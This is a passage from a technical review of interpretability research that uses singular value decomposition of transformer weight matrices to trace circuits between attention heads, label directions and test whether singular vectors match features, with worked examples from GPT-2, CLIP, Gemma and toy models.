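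This is a substantial reduction for one direction out of 64 in one of four heads. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the direction with the highest composition score in each inhibition head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept only the direction with the largest singular value. Here, the composition score was a much better guide to a direction's importance than its singular value.

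They also replaced a head's output with a chosen multiple of its writing direction. Scaling 8.10.1 one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second. This happened regardless of which name was the right answer, so the direction carries the name's position, not the name itself. Random heads and unrelated directions had no such effect.

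Interventions of this kind can mislead because changing activations along a direction can affect behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned. As a check, Merullo and colleagues exchanged the activity in these subspaces between closely matched prompts. The exchange removed 97.5% of the right name's lead on average, and the model switched to the other name 35% of the time. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task removed 111.5% of the lead and switched the answer 45.1% of the time. The inhibition directions therefore come close to the optimised one in effect, even though Merullo and colleagues found them from the weights.

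### Where the weights are not enough

The method failed for key composition. Merullo and colleagues scored the directions of previous-token head 4.11 against induction head 5.5, and none stood out. A possible reason is that a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which is hard to encode in one or two directions. One direction is enough for a simpler distinction, such as whether a name came first or second. The result covers only one kind of interaction between heads, but the successful cases are not a random sample, because Merullo and colleagues concentrated on the kinds of composition where a few directions stood out.

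A high score also does not guarantee that a connection plays a role in the task. Of the heads not previously linked to 9.9, head 8.3 had the strongest connection, through direction 8.3.0, but removing that direction changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 tends to attend to nouns that suit the current verb, such as "pork" after "eating", so the connection may matter in other text. Merullo and colleagues tested this by adding a large multiple of the direction to the residual stream, but the effect on 9.9 varied across examples.

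### An index for lists

The inhibition directions also help GPT-2 small pick an item from a longer list. Merullo and colleagues gave it prompts that list several objects to buy and then repeat all but one in a different order. The model has to name the missing object. It gets worse at this as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last object whether or not that is correct.

Scaling one inhibition direction could only move head 9.9's attention between the first and last objects. Merullo and colleagues then varied three directions together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and, apparently, 8.10 (the paper's label for the third seems to be a misprint). They tried every combination of 21 values per direction. The three-dimensional space divided into regions, and in each region head 9.9 attended most to the object at a particular position in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became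 small and began to break up.

Setting the three directions to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four objects. The researchers had to know the answer's position to choose the region, so the change did not make the model better at working out which object was missing. The experiment shows that these directions can control which item the model retrieves, and that the model often fails to set them correctly.

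### Tracing signals back from attention scores

A composition score describes what two heads could exchange on any input. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, look for what they exchange on one particular prompt. They start with the head that receives the signal and work backwards:

1. Choose a head that gives more than half its attention to one token, and split that attention score into the 64 terms σₖ(uₖ·r)(vₖ·s) from the SVD of Ω, with the biases included.
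2. Discard the largest possible set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are the largest positive ones, and their singular vectors span the "signal" subspaces for the query and key tokens.
3. Project the output of every earlier head onto those subspaces to estimate how much each head contributed to the score.
4. Keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution, and repeat the process for each of them that also gives more than half its attention to one token.

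If the terms were 9, 4, 1, −2 and −3, step 2 would keep only the 9, because the other four add up to zero. The rule is convenient, but it discards the 4, which raises the score.

On 256 indirect-object prompts, step 2 usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six directions. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many. Franco and Crovella point out that a head has to compare tokens along many dimensions to detect that they are identical. The number of terms was also small on ordinary text from the Pile, so the small number is not specific to the indirect-object task.

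Connections are much easier to trace using only the signal. When Franco and Crovella measured contributions to name mover 9.9 using all 64 directions, many heads scored highly and the known connections were hard to see. When they used only the signal, inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 stood out.

They then traced back from all three name movers. About half of the heads on the most frequent connections belonged to the circuit found by Wang and colleagues (precision 0.52), and these made up about two-thirds of that circuit (recall 0.69). Some of the other heads may also belong in the circuit. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and passes information to heads 4.11 and 8.6.

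To test individual connections, Franco and Crovella subtracted the signal from an earlier head's output or added a second copy of it. With some exceptions, subtraction reduced the correct name's lead and addition increased it. The method selects directions that raise the later head's attention score, so some effect on that head's attention is expected. The effect on the model's final answer is better evidence, especially since the changes were tiny. When they changed only one later head's input, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999.

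In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) change the method in two ways. As the previous section explained, a large term does not affect attention if it is the same for every key token, so they measure how much more a head attends to one token than to the others on average. They also look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, without which the head would not have attended to the token.

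*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models with rotary position encoding, for which Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key composition. It shows that under mild conditions on rank, a single matrix per head can give the correct scores. Rotary encoding gives a different Ω at each distance, but one can keep Ω fixed by moving the position into the token vectors. If W_Q has full rank, there is always a vector r′ for which W_Q r′ equals the rotated query RᵢW_Q r. The same works for keys, with a vector s′, and r′ and s′ then give the correct score with the unrotated Ω.

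### Separate or overlapping channels

The singular directions of a single head are orthogonal, but this is true of any matrix, so it is not evidence that each pair of heads has a private, orthogonal channel in the residual stream.

GPT-2 small doesn't have enough dimensions for all its heads to use mutually orthogonal subspaces. For example, its 144 heads each read 64 dimensions of the query token, but a 768-dimensional stream can hold only 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of that size. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces, but disjoint subspaces need not be orthogonal. Two lines at 45 degrees meet only at the origin, yet projecting a vector from one line onto the other preserves half its squared length. Franco and Crovella found that most earlier heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of each later head.

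Signals that occupy few dimensions reduce the resulting interference. On average, a random vector has 8.3% (64/768) of its squared length in the 64-dimensional subspace that a head reads, but only 0.8% (6/768) in a six-dimensional signal subspace like that of head 8.6. Training may also reduce interference by making signals closer to orthogonal. In a toy model by Franco and colleagues, the features that a head attends to become nearly orthogonal to all the others.

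Some channels appear to be shared. In the 2024 study, Franco and Crovella compared removing a signal from the input of one later head with removing it from the stream, where all later heads can read it. Removing it from the stream sometimes had a larger effect, presumably because several heads use the same signal, and sometimes a smaller effect, presumably because components in between alter the signal. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints that some heads and neurons erase information from the stream, which could be one such change. The 2025 paper also reports "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads".

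The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small all send a signal to head 9.9, but their writing directions cannot all be parallel. If they were, varying three of them would only move the signal along a single direction, and head 9.9 could not have selected items in the middle of a list. Several heads seem to write into a small shared subspace, each along a somewhat different direction.

Researchers can also start from a subspace and look for the heads that use it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) first identifies subspaces that affect a model's answers about what characters in a story believe. It then measures how strongly each head's query and value matrices read from those subspaces. The heads that read most strongly are mostly in later layers, which agrees with the paper's other evidence about where the model retrieves the answer.

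### Cores that recur across training runs

If a low-dimensional subspace reflects the task and not an accident of training, an equivalent subspace should appear when the model is trained again. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tests this by looking for directions along which activations vary a lot and to which the task's outputs are sensitive. Schiffman calls the resulting subspace a core, which is "sufficient" if the model still performs the task when only the core remains, and "necessary" if removing it reduces performance to near chance.

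The simplest test used three small transformers that learned to predict random sequences drawn from four symbols, where each symbol depends only on the one before. Each model had a necessary and sufficient core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores of different models overlapped by only 0.02–0.04, and Schiffman describes them as nearly orthogonal. Random three-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 3/64 = 0.047 on average, so the low overlap is roughly what chance would produce. Rotating the whole residual stream would not change a model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

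The cores carried the same information. After the best linear matching of their coordinates, the correlation between models was about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a linear map from each core's state at one step to its state at the next, and the map's eigenvalues closely matched those of the process that generated the symbols.

This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because any three-dimensional core that records only the current symbol would match the others and have the right eigenvalues. Four symbols can be represented as four points in three dimensions, and a linear map plus a shift can turn any such arrangement into any other, as long as the points do not lie in one plane. The ablations are stronger evidence, because they show that the models depend on these three dimensions and hardly at all on the other 61.

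The size of a core can depend on how long training continues. Schiffman trained networks to add numbers modulo 53, which they can do with rotations at any one of 26 frequencies. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as the networks spread the computation over more frequencies. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had learned to generalise, the cores stayed smaller.

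This seems to contradict the earlier result that weight decay lowers rank. Schiffman's explanation is that the penalty grows with the square of each frequency's strength. One frequency of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two of strength ½ have a total penalty of ½. But if each strength were the product of two weights, as in the earlier derivation, the penalty would be proportional to the strength, and splitting it would not reduce the penalty. Whether weight decay concentrates or spreads a computation therefore depends on how the weights implement it.

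Schiffman also extracted cores from six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each model, the choice between singular and plural verbs depended on a single direction. Reversing the activations along this direction made the wrong verb more likely than the correct one. It also caused agreement errors in freely generated text, including with verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the direction.

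In the indirect-object task, a core of 7–21 dimensions at the end of the sentence could control the answer, but removing it left performance largely intact. Performance fell towards chance only when Schiffman also removed a second core, at the repeated name. Together the two cores had 16–143 dimensions, depending on the model, although 6–51 were enough to perform the task. This redundancy would help explain why removing one direction from one inhibition head in GPT-2 small has only a modest effect.

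When Schiffman altered the core at the repeated name, a linear map from that core predicted, on average, 77% of the change in the core at the end of the sentence. After aligning the activations of two models, Schiffman could use one model's map in the other and still predict 60% of the change. The models may therefore use similar mechanisms, but some of the agreement could come from the task alone. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in which name is repeated, and any model that solves the task has to carry that information from the repeated name to the end of the sentence.

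## What individual singular vectors appear to represent

Merullo and colleagues worked out what the inhibition directions do by changing them and measuring the effect on a later head. Millidge and Black (2022) instead translated singular vectors into words, which is quicker and needs no input text. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, they judged that roughly 70–80% of the 50 strongest singular vectors had a clear theme.

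### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

The method applies the unembedding matrix to a singular vector instead of to the final residual-stream vector. For a singular vector u, token t gets the score eₜ·u, where eₜ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Millidge and Black listed the highest-scoring tokens and looked for a common theme. They also listed the highest-scoring tokens for −u, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

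In the output–value matrix of one late head, most of the singular vectors' token lists concerned media. One list was about writing, the next two about recordings, another two about newspapers and journals, and a later one about social media. In another head, one end of a vector corresponded to words for fire and the other end to words for ice. The first singular vector was usually an exception, because its list contained only very common or very rare tokens.

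To measure how often the lists made sense, Millidge and Black spent about six hours rating 960 vectors, 40 from the MLP input matrix of each layer. A vector passed if about 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The pass rate rose steadily with depth. It was higher for vectors in the middle of the 40 than for the first and last.

Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. About 40–50% of the labels passed in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. The pass rate did not vary with a vector's rank in the spectrum, which they call a major inconsistency with their own ratings. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second prompt caught only some of these.

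The method worked much less well on query–key matrices. A list of top tokens also leaves out most of the vector. When Millidge and Black converted a vector's top tokens back into a vector, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original, so the list accounted for about a quarter of the original's squared length.

### What else could produce a readable list

A singular vector's top tokens could form a readable list because of the unembedding matrix rather than the weights under study. Words with related meanings have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction that scores "dog" highly tends to score "puppy" highly too. If the two words' vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and a random direction ranks "dog" first among 50,000 tokens, "puppy" will be in the top 15 nearly half the time, compared with 0.03% of the time for an unrelated word.

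Millidge and Black checked for this by applying the method to random Gaussian matrices, and saw no themes. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But random directions are spread evenly over the whole space, while a trained matrix's singular vectors may lie closer to the directions along which word vectors differ most. One reader noted in the discussion of their results that the leading principal directions of the token embeddings are readable too. A stricter control would compare each singular vector with random mixtures of the same matrix's leading singular vectors.

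Such a control would also address a second objection, that singular vectors with similar singular values are unstable. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes, and adding 0.01 to both zero entries rotates them by 32 degrees. If the first entry were 2 instead of 1.01, the same change would rotate them by only 0.6 degrees. Millidge and Black found that a head's singular values fall roughly exponentially. If 64 values fall exponentially from 10 to 1, each is less than 4% below the one before, so small changes in the weights could mix neighbouring vectors considerably. The subspace spanned by those neighbouring vectors would be more stable than the individual vectors.

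Other readers objected that superposition limits what an SVD can find, since in 768 dimensions it returns at most 768 directions, even if the model stores 10,000 features. The authors replied that they had decomposed weights, not activations, and did not expect superposition to work the same way in weights. They argued that if the model stores related features close together, a singular vector should capture at least their average. They conceded that the model might use combinations of several singular vectors, and that their method could not rule this out.

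### Learned masks in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues ran an experiment on GPT-2 small related to the question of what would happen if someone removed every unreadable direction, or every readable one. However, they selected directions by their effect on the model's predictions rather than by readability, and interpreted them afterwards.

They gave each singular direction in every attention and MLP matrix a mask value m between 0 and 1. In the output–value and MLP matrices, a direction receives m times its normal input plus (1 − m) times its input from a similar prompt with a different answer. In the query–key matrices, m multiplies the singular value. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts the masks to minimise

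KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ Σ m

The first term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The second pushes masks towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues counted a direction as kept if its mask stayed above 0.01. Besides the indirect-object task, they used one in which the model must complete a date range with a year later than the starting year, and one in which it must choose a pronoun that matches a name.

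| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, full → masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.86 |

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models give the same top answer. The low value for the year task may be misleading, because each prompt has many correct answers and the masked model could choose a different one from the full model. It is impossible to tell without an accuracy figure.

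For the indirect-object task, 8.7% of the roughly 37,000 directions is about 3,200. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit contain slightly more directions than that, although their circuit also leaves all the MLP layers intact. The explanation using masks is therefore not much smaller than a list of whole heads. Ahmad and colleagues state that their masks reproduce the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values, but the paper's tables don't include the figures.

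They then looked more closely at name mover 9.6 and described three directions of its query–key matrix (counting here from one):

- The 1st, with a mask of 0.53, gives the first token of the prompt a score 20–25 times higher than later tokens.
- The 7th, with a mask of 0.64, separates names from actions. Names score 3.5 on average, and verbs such as "went" and "gave" score −4.4.
- The 28th, with a mask of 0.97, responds to names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

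The third label does not fit all of the evidence. The word "and" scores between 2.9 and 3.9 on the 28th direction, higher than the second "Kevin" does. The prompts also follow a few templates, so a direction that responds to position in the sentence could look like one that responds to names. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge having no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate functions. They also note that their masks can weaken a direction but cannot rotate it, and that the method does not fully establish what each direction causes.

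### When a readable direction does not matter to the task

In the pronoun task, one direction's word list is clearly misleading. The strongest direction in the output–value matrix of head 11.7, with a singular value of 22.07, has a mask of nearly zero, even though its top tokens ("herself", "Her" and "her") would lead a reader to expect it to help choose between "he" and "she".

Ahmad and colleagues found that the direction in head 11.7 has a low mask because it pushes towards feminine pronouns by almost the same amount whether the right answer is "he" or "she". The head's input has an average dot product with the reading direction of 0.755 when the answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she". Multiplying the difference by the singular value gives a change in output of 0.4. A direction in head 10.9 with a similar word list has a smaller singular value, 9.15, but its output changes by 8.5 between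 the two contexts. The direction in 11.7 can still have an effect despite its low mask, because the mask replaces its activity with its activity on a matched prompt, which is nearly the same. Setting the direction to zero could shift the model towards "he" in both contexts.

Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the activity of the pronoun directions with its average in the opposite context. At normal strength, this turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". At double strength, the figures were 100% and 67%, and at five times normal strength, both were 100%.

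These flips are weaker evidence than they seem, because a large enough change in the right direction was bound to alter the prediction. The researchers had chosen directions whose unembedding scores favour one set of pronouns, and they added the change to the final residual stream, just before the unembedding, so no later layer could respond to it. The result at normal strength is more informative because it shows how much these directions contribute under ordinary conditions. A comparison with random directions of the same size would also have helped.

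### Singular vectors and concepts in CLIP

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, allows a more demanding test because it places images and text in one shared space, where a singular vector from the image side can be compared with whole phrases. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study the writing directions of the output–value matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP model.

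Listing the nearest phrases can miss part of a vector's meaning. If a vector stands for a red apple and the dictionary has only "red" and "apple", the closest match captures half of it. The researchers therefore write each vector as a weighted sum of a few phrases:

1. Choose the phrase that points most nearly in the same direction as the vector.
2. Find the best non-negative weight for it and subtract the result from the vector.
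3. Choose a phrase close to what remains, with a bonus for being similar to the phrases already chosen, and recalculate all the weights.
4. Repeat until the sum has the planned number of phrases.

One vector gave "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and other winter phrases. Another gave "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it responds to pairs of things. A language model rated the phrase sets as fairly coherent, but the ratings are weak evidence about the vectors because step 3 favours coherent sets.

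Other tests avoid this problem. When Gentile and colleagues replaced all the writing directions in the last layer with reconstructions built from the phrases, the model classified images almost as well as before. They also retrieved the images that best matched each vector, and these images fitted the phrases well when scored with a second model, particularly in the last layer. The phrases had been chosen without using any images, so this was a prediction that could have failed.

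The strongest result concerns Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which some birds appear against the wrong habitat. The unedited model relies too much on the background. A language model picked out the singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds, and the researchers set their singular values to zero. The table gives overall accuracy and accuracy for the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

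| Edit | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| The same number of singular values, chosen at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads, chosen by an earlier labelling method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Singular vectors labelled as background | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen singular vectors made the model slightly worse, so the labels identify the right ones to remove. This does not show that singular vectors are better units than other directions in the same subspaces. Removing whole heads also produced most of the improvement.

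Other edits had much smaller effects. Strengthening vectors related to a classification task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets. Suppressing vectors associated with nudity and violence barely changed how often the model retrieved safe content for unsafe queries. With unsafe captions as queries, the rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, while a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

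### Labels from the text that activates a direction

Directions can also be labeled from the passages that activate them. This method doesn't use the unembedding, so it suits query–key matrices better. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply it to the three strongest singular directions of every head in Llama 3.2 1B. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a direction and describes what they have in common. They then score how well the description predicts which passages activate the direction, using F1, which counts both missed passages and false alarms. A perfect description scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.143.

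In head 25 of layer 11, the second query direction was described as "words related to celebrating cultural or religious festivals", and its paired key direction as relating to months, holidays and seasonal events. These descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.00. The head attends from "pumpkin" to earlier words about Halloween, and setting this pair's singular value to zero weakened that attention. Another pair in the same head responds to phrases about where someone comes from, so a single label would not fully describe the head.

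Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may have functions that are hard to describe by listing words. They also warn that a high score does not prove a direction is meaningful, because earlier work found that the same kind of labelling produces plausible descriptions of random features. The 0.143 figure does not address this problem, since it is the score for random guessing rather than for descriptions written for random directions.

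The ablation is also a limited test of the label. If the pair's term in the attention score is positive, setting its singular value to zero must lower the score, whether or not the label is correct. The experiment shows that the term was large enough to matter in this example, but a better test would use the label to predict how the head behaves on new text, including text where the term should be inactive.

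### MLP layers and the effect of depth

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into "detector–effector units". In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the unit writes its partner vector to the output. They also measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction, and report that their method is orders of magnitude faster than training sparse autoencoders or transcoders.

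The SVD splits a single matrix into directions whose contributions to the output add up exactly. Across a whole MLP layer, the effects of the input matrix's directions don't generally add up, because a nonlinear function acts between the input and output matrices. Suppose one direction sends (1, 1) to two neurons, another sends (2, −2), and the nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero. Separately, the two directions produce (1, 1) and (2, 0), which add up to (3, 1). Together, they send (3, −1) to the neurons, which produce (3, 0). The contributions of the output matrix's directions still add up exactly because they come after the nonlinearity.

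Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, question whether SVD should be applied to a whole matrix. They split the columns of each matrix in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, into blocks and compute a separate SVD for each block. On 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, they measure the average share of a matrix's output that lies along each writing direction, minus the share along a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, this difference was 0.122 for the blocks and 0.015 for the whole matrix.

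This comparison is unfair to the whole-matrix SVD. With the default settings, each method supplies 36 directions. The SVD's directions are orthogonal, so their shares cannot add up to more than 1 or average more than 1/36 ≈ 0.028. They average 0.015, which means that together they account for about 54% of the output. The block directions can overlap, and their shares add up to more than 4, so many must be nearly parallel. Thirty-six copies of one common output direction could also score well on this measure.

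Manvi and Tajreen's steering experiment is more useful here because it tests whether a direction's word list predicts its effect on the model's logits. They added a writing direction to the residual stream, measured the change in every token's logit, and compared these changes with the direction's unembedding scores, which are used to make the word list. For MLP layers, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.15 and 0.54 in layers 9–12, and 0.91 in the last layer.

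In Gemma's early MLP layers, a direction's word list is almost no guide to its effect on the output. This could help explain why Millidge and Black found fewer readable vectors in early layers. The unreadable ones may have clear functions that don't show up when they are projected through the unembedding, because later layers transform what they add to the residual stream.

### When a direction deserves a name

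Four questions help to judge the label given to a singular vector. Do random directions look just as meaningful? Does the label predict anything about data not used to produce it? Does intervening on the direction have the effect the label implies? Do sparse autoencoder features capture the same concept better?

| Study | Random control | Prediction | Intervention | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
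| Millidge and Black | random matrices, judged by eye | effect on the word "fire" | removed single vectors | no |
| Ahmad and colleagues | reported without figures | none from the labels | masks and pronoun swaps | no |
| Gentile and colleagues | random singular vectors | matching images, Waterbirds | removed and rescaled vectors | general properties only |
| Cho and colleagues | random guessing only | which passages activate a vector | removed single query–key pairs | no |
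| Manvi and Tajreen | random directions | changes in logits | added directions | no |

A readable label is weaker evidence than a predicted effect because a reader can find a theme after seeing the words, even if the model makes no use of that theme. The list of words a direction favours does not depend on how often the direction is active, whether its activity varies with the task, or what later layers do with it. In head 11.7, the label fairly described the favoured words but was misleading about the direction's role in choosing a pronoun.

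Some predicted effects are also weak evidence for a vector's label because they follow largely from how the label was chosen. Millidge and Black found that removing the "fire" vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" more than removing other vectors did, and that removing the "ice" vector raised it. But the "fire" vector got its label from its unembedding score for "fire", and its direct effect on the "fire" logit is that score times the vector's activity, apart from the final rescaling. The experiment does show that the vector was active on the prompt and that later layers did not cancel its effect. Removing one vector was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour.

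The Waterbirds edit gave stronger evidence, because the labelling method did not guarantee that removing "background" vectors would improve bird classification. To show that the singular vectors themselves are the right units, researchers would need to repeat the edit with rotated directions from the same subspace and with sparse autoencoder features for the same concept. If the rotated directions worked equally well, the evidence would support labelling the subspace but not the individual vectors.

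## When singular vectors coincide with features

Although singular vectors are always orthogonal and features need not be, many studies of attention heads, including those by Merullo and colleagues, Ahmad and colleagues, and Franco and Crovella, treat singular vectors as candidate features. Franco and colleagues call this an "implicit assumption" of the earlier work and ask when it holds.

### How the SVD mixes features

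Suppose a head has learned two rules. It attends when feature a₁ is in the query token and b₁ is in the key token, and also when a₂ is in the query token and b₂ is in the key token. If all four features are unit vectors, the query–key matrix is

M = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the rules. Let a₁·a₂ = b₁·b₂ = 0.1, so a₁ and a₂ are about 84 degrees apart, as are b₁ and b₂. If both strengths are 1, then

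M(b₁ + b₂) = 1.1(a₁ + a₂)

M(b₁ − b₂) = 0.9(a₁ − a₂)

The sum and difference of two unit vectors are orthogonal, so these equations give the SVD. The singular values are 1.1 and 0.9, and the singular vectors are the sums and differences of the features, scaled to length one. Neither singular direction matches a rule, and even the left singular vector closest to a₁ has a cosine of only 0.74 with it.

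The table shows how the match depends on the overlap (the dot product between the two features on each side) and on the strengths.

| Overlap | Strengths | Singular values | Cosine of u₁ with a₁ | Cosine of u₂ with a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1, 1 | 1.01, 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 2, 1 | 2.02, 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1 | 2.37, 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
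| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | arbitrary | arbitrary |

If two features have equal strengths, the singular vectors are sums and differences of the features even when their overlap is only 0.01. When the overlap is exactly zero, the two singular values are equal, so the SVD can return the features or any rotation of them. Making the strengths different solves this problem, but it can't make both singular vectors match features that overlap a lot. If u₁ lies along a₁, u₂ must be orthogonal to a₁, so it can't lie along a₂, which overlaps with a₁.

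Alignment of several features therefore needs nearly orthogonal features and well-separated strengths. For a small overlap c on both sides and s₁ greater than s₂, u₁ tilts away from a₁ by an angle θ given by

tan 2θ ≈ 2c s₂ / (s₁ − s₂)

Two random directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically overlap by about 0.036. If two rules overlap by that much in both their input and output directions, and their strengths differ by 4%, the singular vectors tilt about 30 degrees away from the rules' directions.

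### A toy model with visible features

To test whether training produces the right conditions, Franco and colleagues add an attention head to the earlier toy model, which stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head compares one query token with several key tokens. Each feature is present in a token with a fixed probability and, if present, has a random strength between 0 and 1.

The researchers set the head's target scores by choosing a number Tᵢⱼ for each pair of features. If feature i has strength fᵢ in the query token and feature j has strength gⱼ in the key token, the target score is the sum of Tᵢⱼfᵢgⱼ over all pairs. The head learns to match the softmax of these scores. The loss is the error in reconstructing the feature strengths plus a constant times the head's error, so the features and the head's weights develop together.

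In the simplest case, T is 1 for one pair of features and 0 for all others. After training, Ω has one large singular value, whose left singular vector matches that pair's query feature and whose right singular vector matches its key feature.

A larger version had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to find, with targets running from 26 down to 7 in steps of 1. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the targets. The features also stayed aligned after large changes to the number of features, the head dimension, the number of key tokens and the weight on the head's error. Alignment failed when each feature was present less than about 4% of the time, because the two features in a pair then occurred together too rarely for the head to learn the pair. Many features of language are much rarer than that, but language models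 also train on far more data.

Rotary position encoding did not prevent alignment either. In one run, three feature pairs had targets that did not depend on position, and a fourth had a target that varied with the distance between the tokens. All four pairs aligned with singular vectors of the unrotated Ω. The three position-independent pairs used the slowly rotating parts of the queries and keys, and the fourth used the part whose frequency matched its target.

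### Why the chosen features become orthogonal

When the head responds to a single pair of features, those two become orthogonal to each other and to the other 18, which share the remaining eight dimensions.

Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction error, which falls when features interfere less. But reconstruction error cannot be the only cause, because it alone leads to the opposite pairs described earlier. The head probably makes such pairs more harmful, because if the query token contained both a feature the head detects and its opposite, the two would cancel and the head would miss the feature.

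The order of events during training is consistent with the head and the features adapting to each other. In a run with four pairs, the left singular vector for the pair with the highest target stabilized around step 1,500, while the matching feature hardly moved. The next singular vector shifted until about step 4,000, and its feature then moved abruptly towards a position orthogonal to the top pair's query feature.

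A theorem in the paper covers part of this process. It assumes that the strongest pair already matches the top singular vectors, holds Ω fixed and lets another pair vary. The loss penalises the squared overlap between the two key features, so if some orthogonal arrangement gives the lowest possible attention error, the best solution must be orthogonal. Because this result follows almost directly from the penalty, the simulations are better evidence that a network would orthogonalise its features without an explicit penalty.

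The toy model also has more room than a real one. In the 100-feature version, the 40 chosen features take 40 of the 50 dimensions, and the other 60 share the remaining 10. GPT-2 small has too many heads for each to have its own dimensions of the residual stream.

### The alignment theorem

Franco and colleagues also prove a result about a single pair when the features are fixed. Let x₁, …, x_N be the unit-length features that can occur in query tokens and y₁, …, y_N those that can occur in key tokens. Let C_X be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all query features, define C_Y in the same way for key features, and assume that both matrices have inverses. If the head should attend when x₁ and y₁ are present, the matrix with the lowest expected loss is

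Ω = α(C_X⁻¹x₁)(C_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive constant. It has rank one, and its singular vectors lie along C_X⁻¹x₁ and C_Y⁻¹y₁. Multiplying by the inverse matrix is called whitening. It corrects for the overlaps among the features.

A two-dimensional example shows what whitening does. Suppose the only query features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then C_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The singular vector points in this direction, which is the best one for detecting x₁ without responding to x₂, but its cosine with x₁ is only 0.8. If C_X is known, multiplying the singular vector by it recovers the direction of x₁.

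The singular vectors match the features exactly if the features are isotropic, meaning that C_X and C_Y are multiples of the identity matrix. Isotropic features can still overlap. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other are isotropic because their C_X is 1.5 times the identity. The singular vector then lies exactly along x₁, even though it has a negative dot product with the other two features.

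The proof relies on the loss being lowest only when the head's attention weights equal the target weights on every input. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax, so equal weights require only that the differences between scores match. Because the queries and the differences between keys span every direction, only one Ω can produce those score differences.

But the target scores in the formal proof come from the whitened matrix above. When there are more features than dimensions, a head generally cannot score exactly 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for every other pair, so the researchers use targets that a head can reach. The vector C_X⁻¹x₁ is a reasonable choice because its readings come closest, by squared error, to 1 for x₁ and 0 for the other features. The theorem therefore shows that training recovers such a matrix if the targets come from one, but not that language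 modelling produces targets of this kind.

### When features crowd into some directions

Real features are far from isotropic. To estimate how far, Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for each layer of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 feature directions. They write

C_X = (N/D)(I + E)

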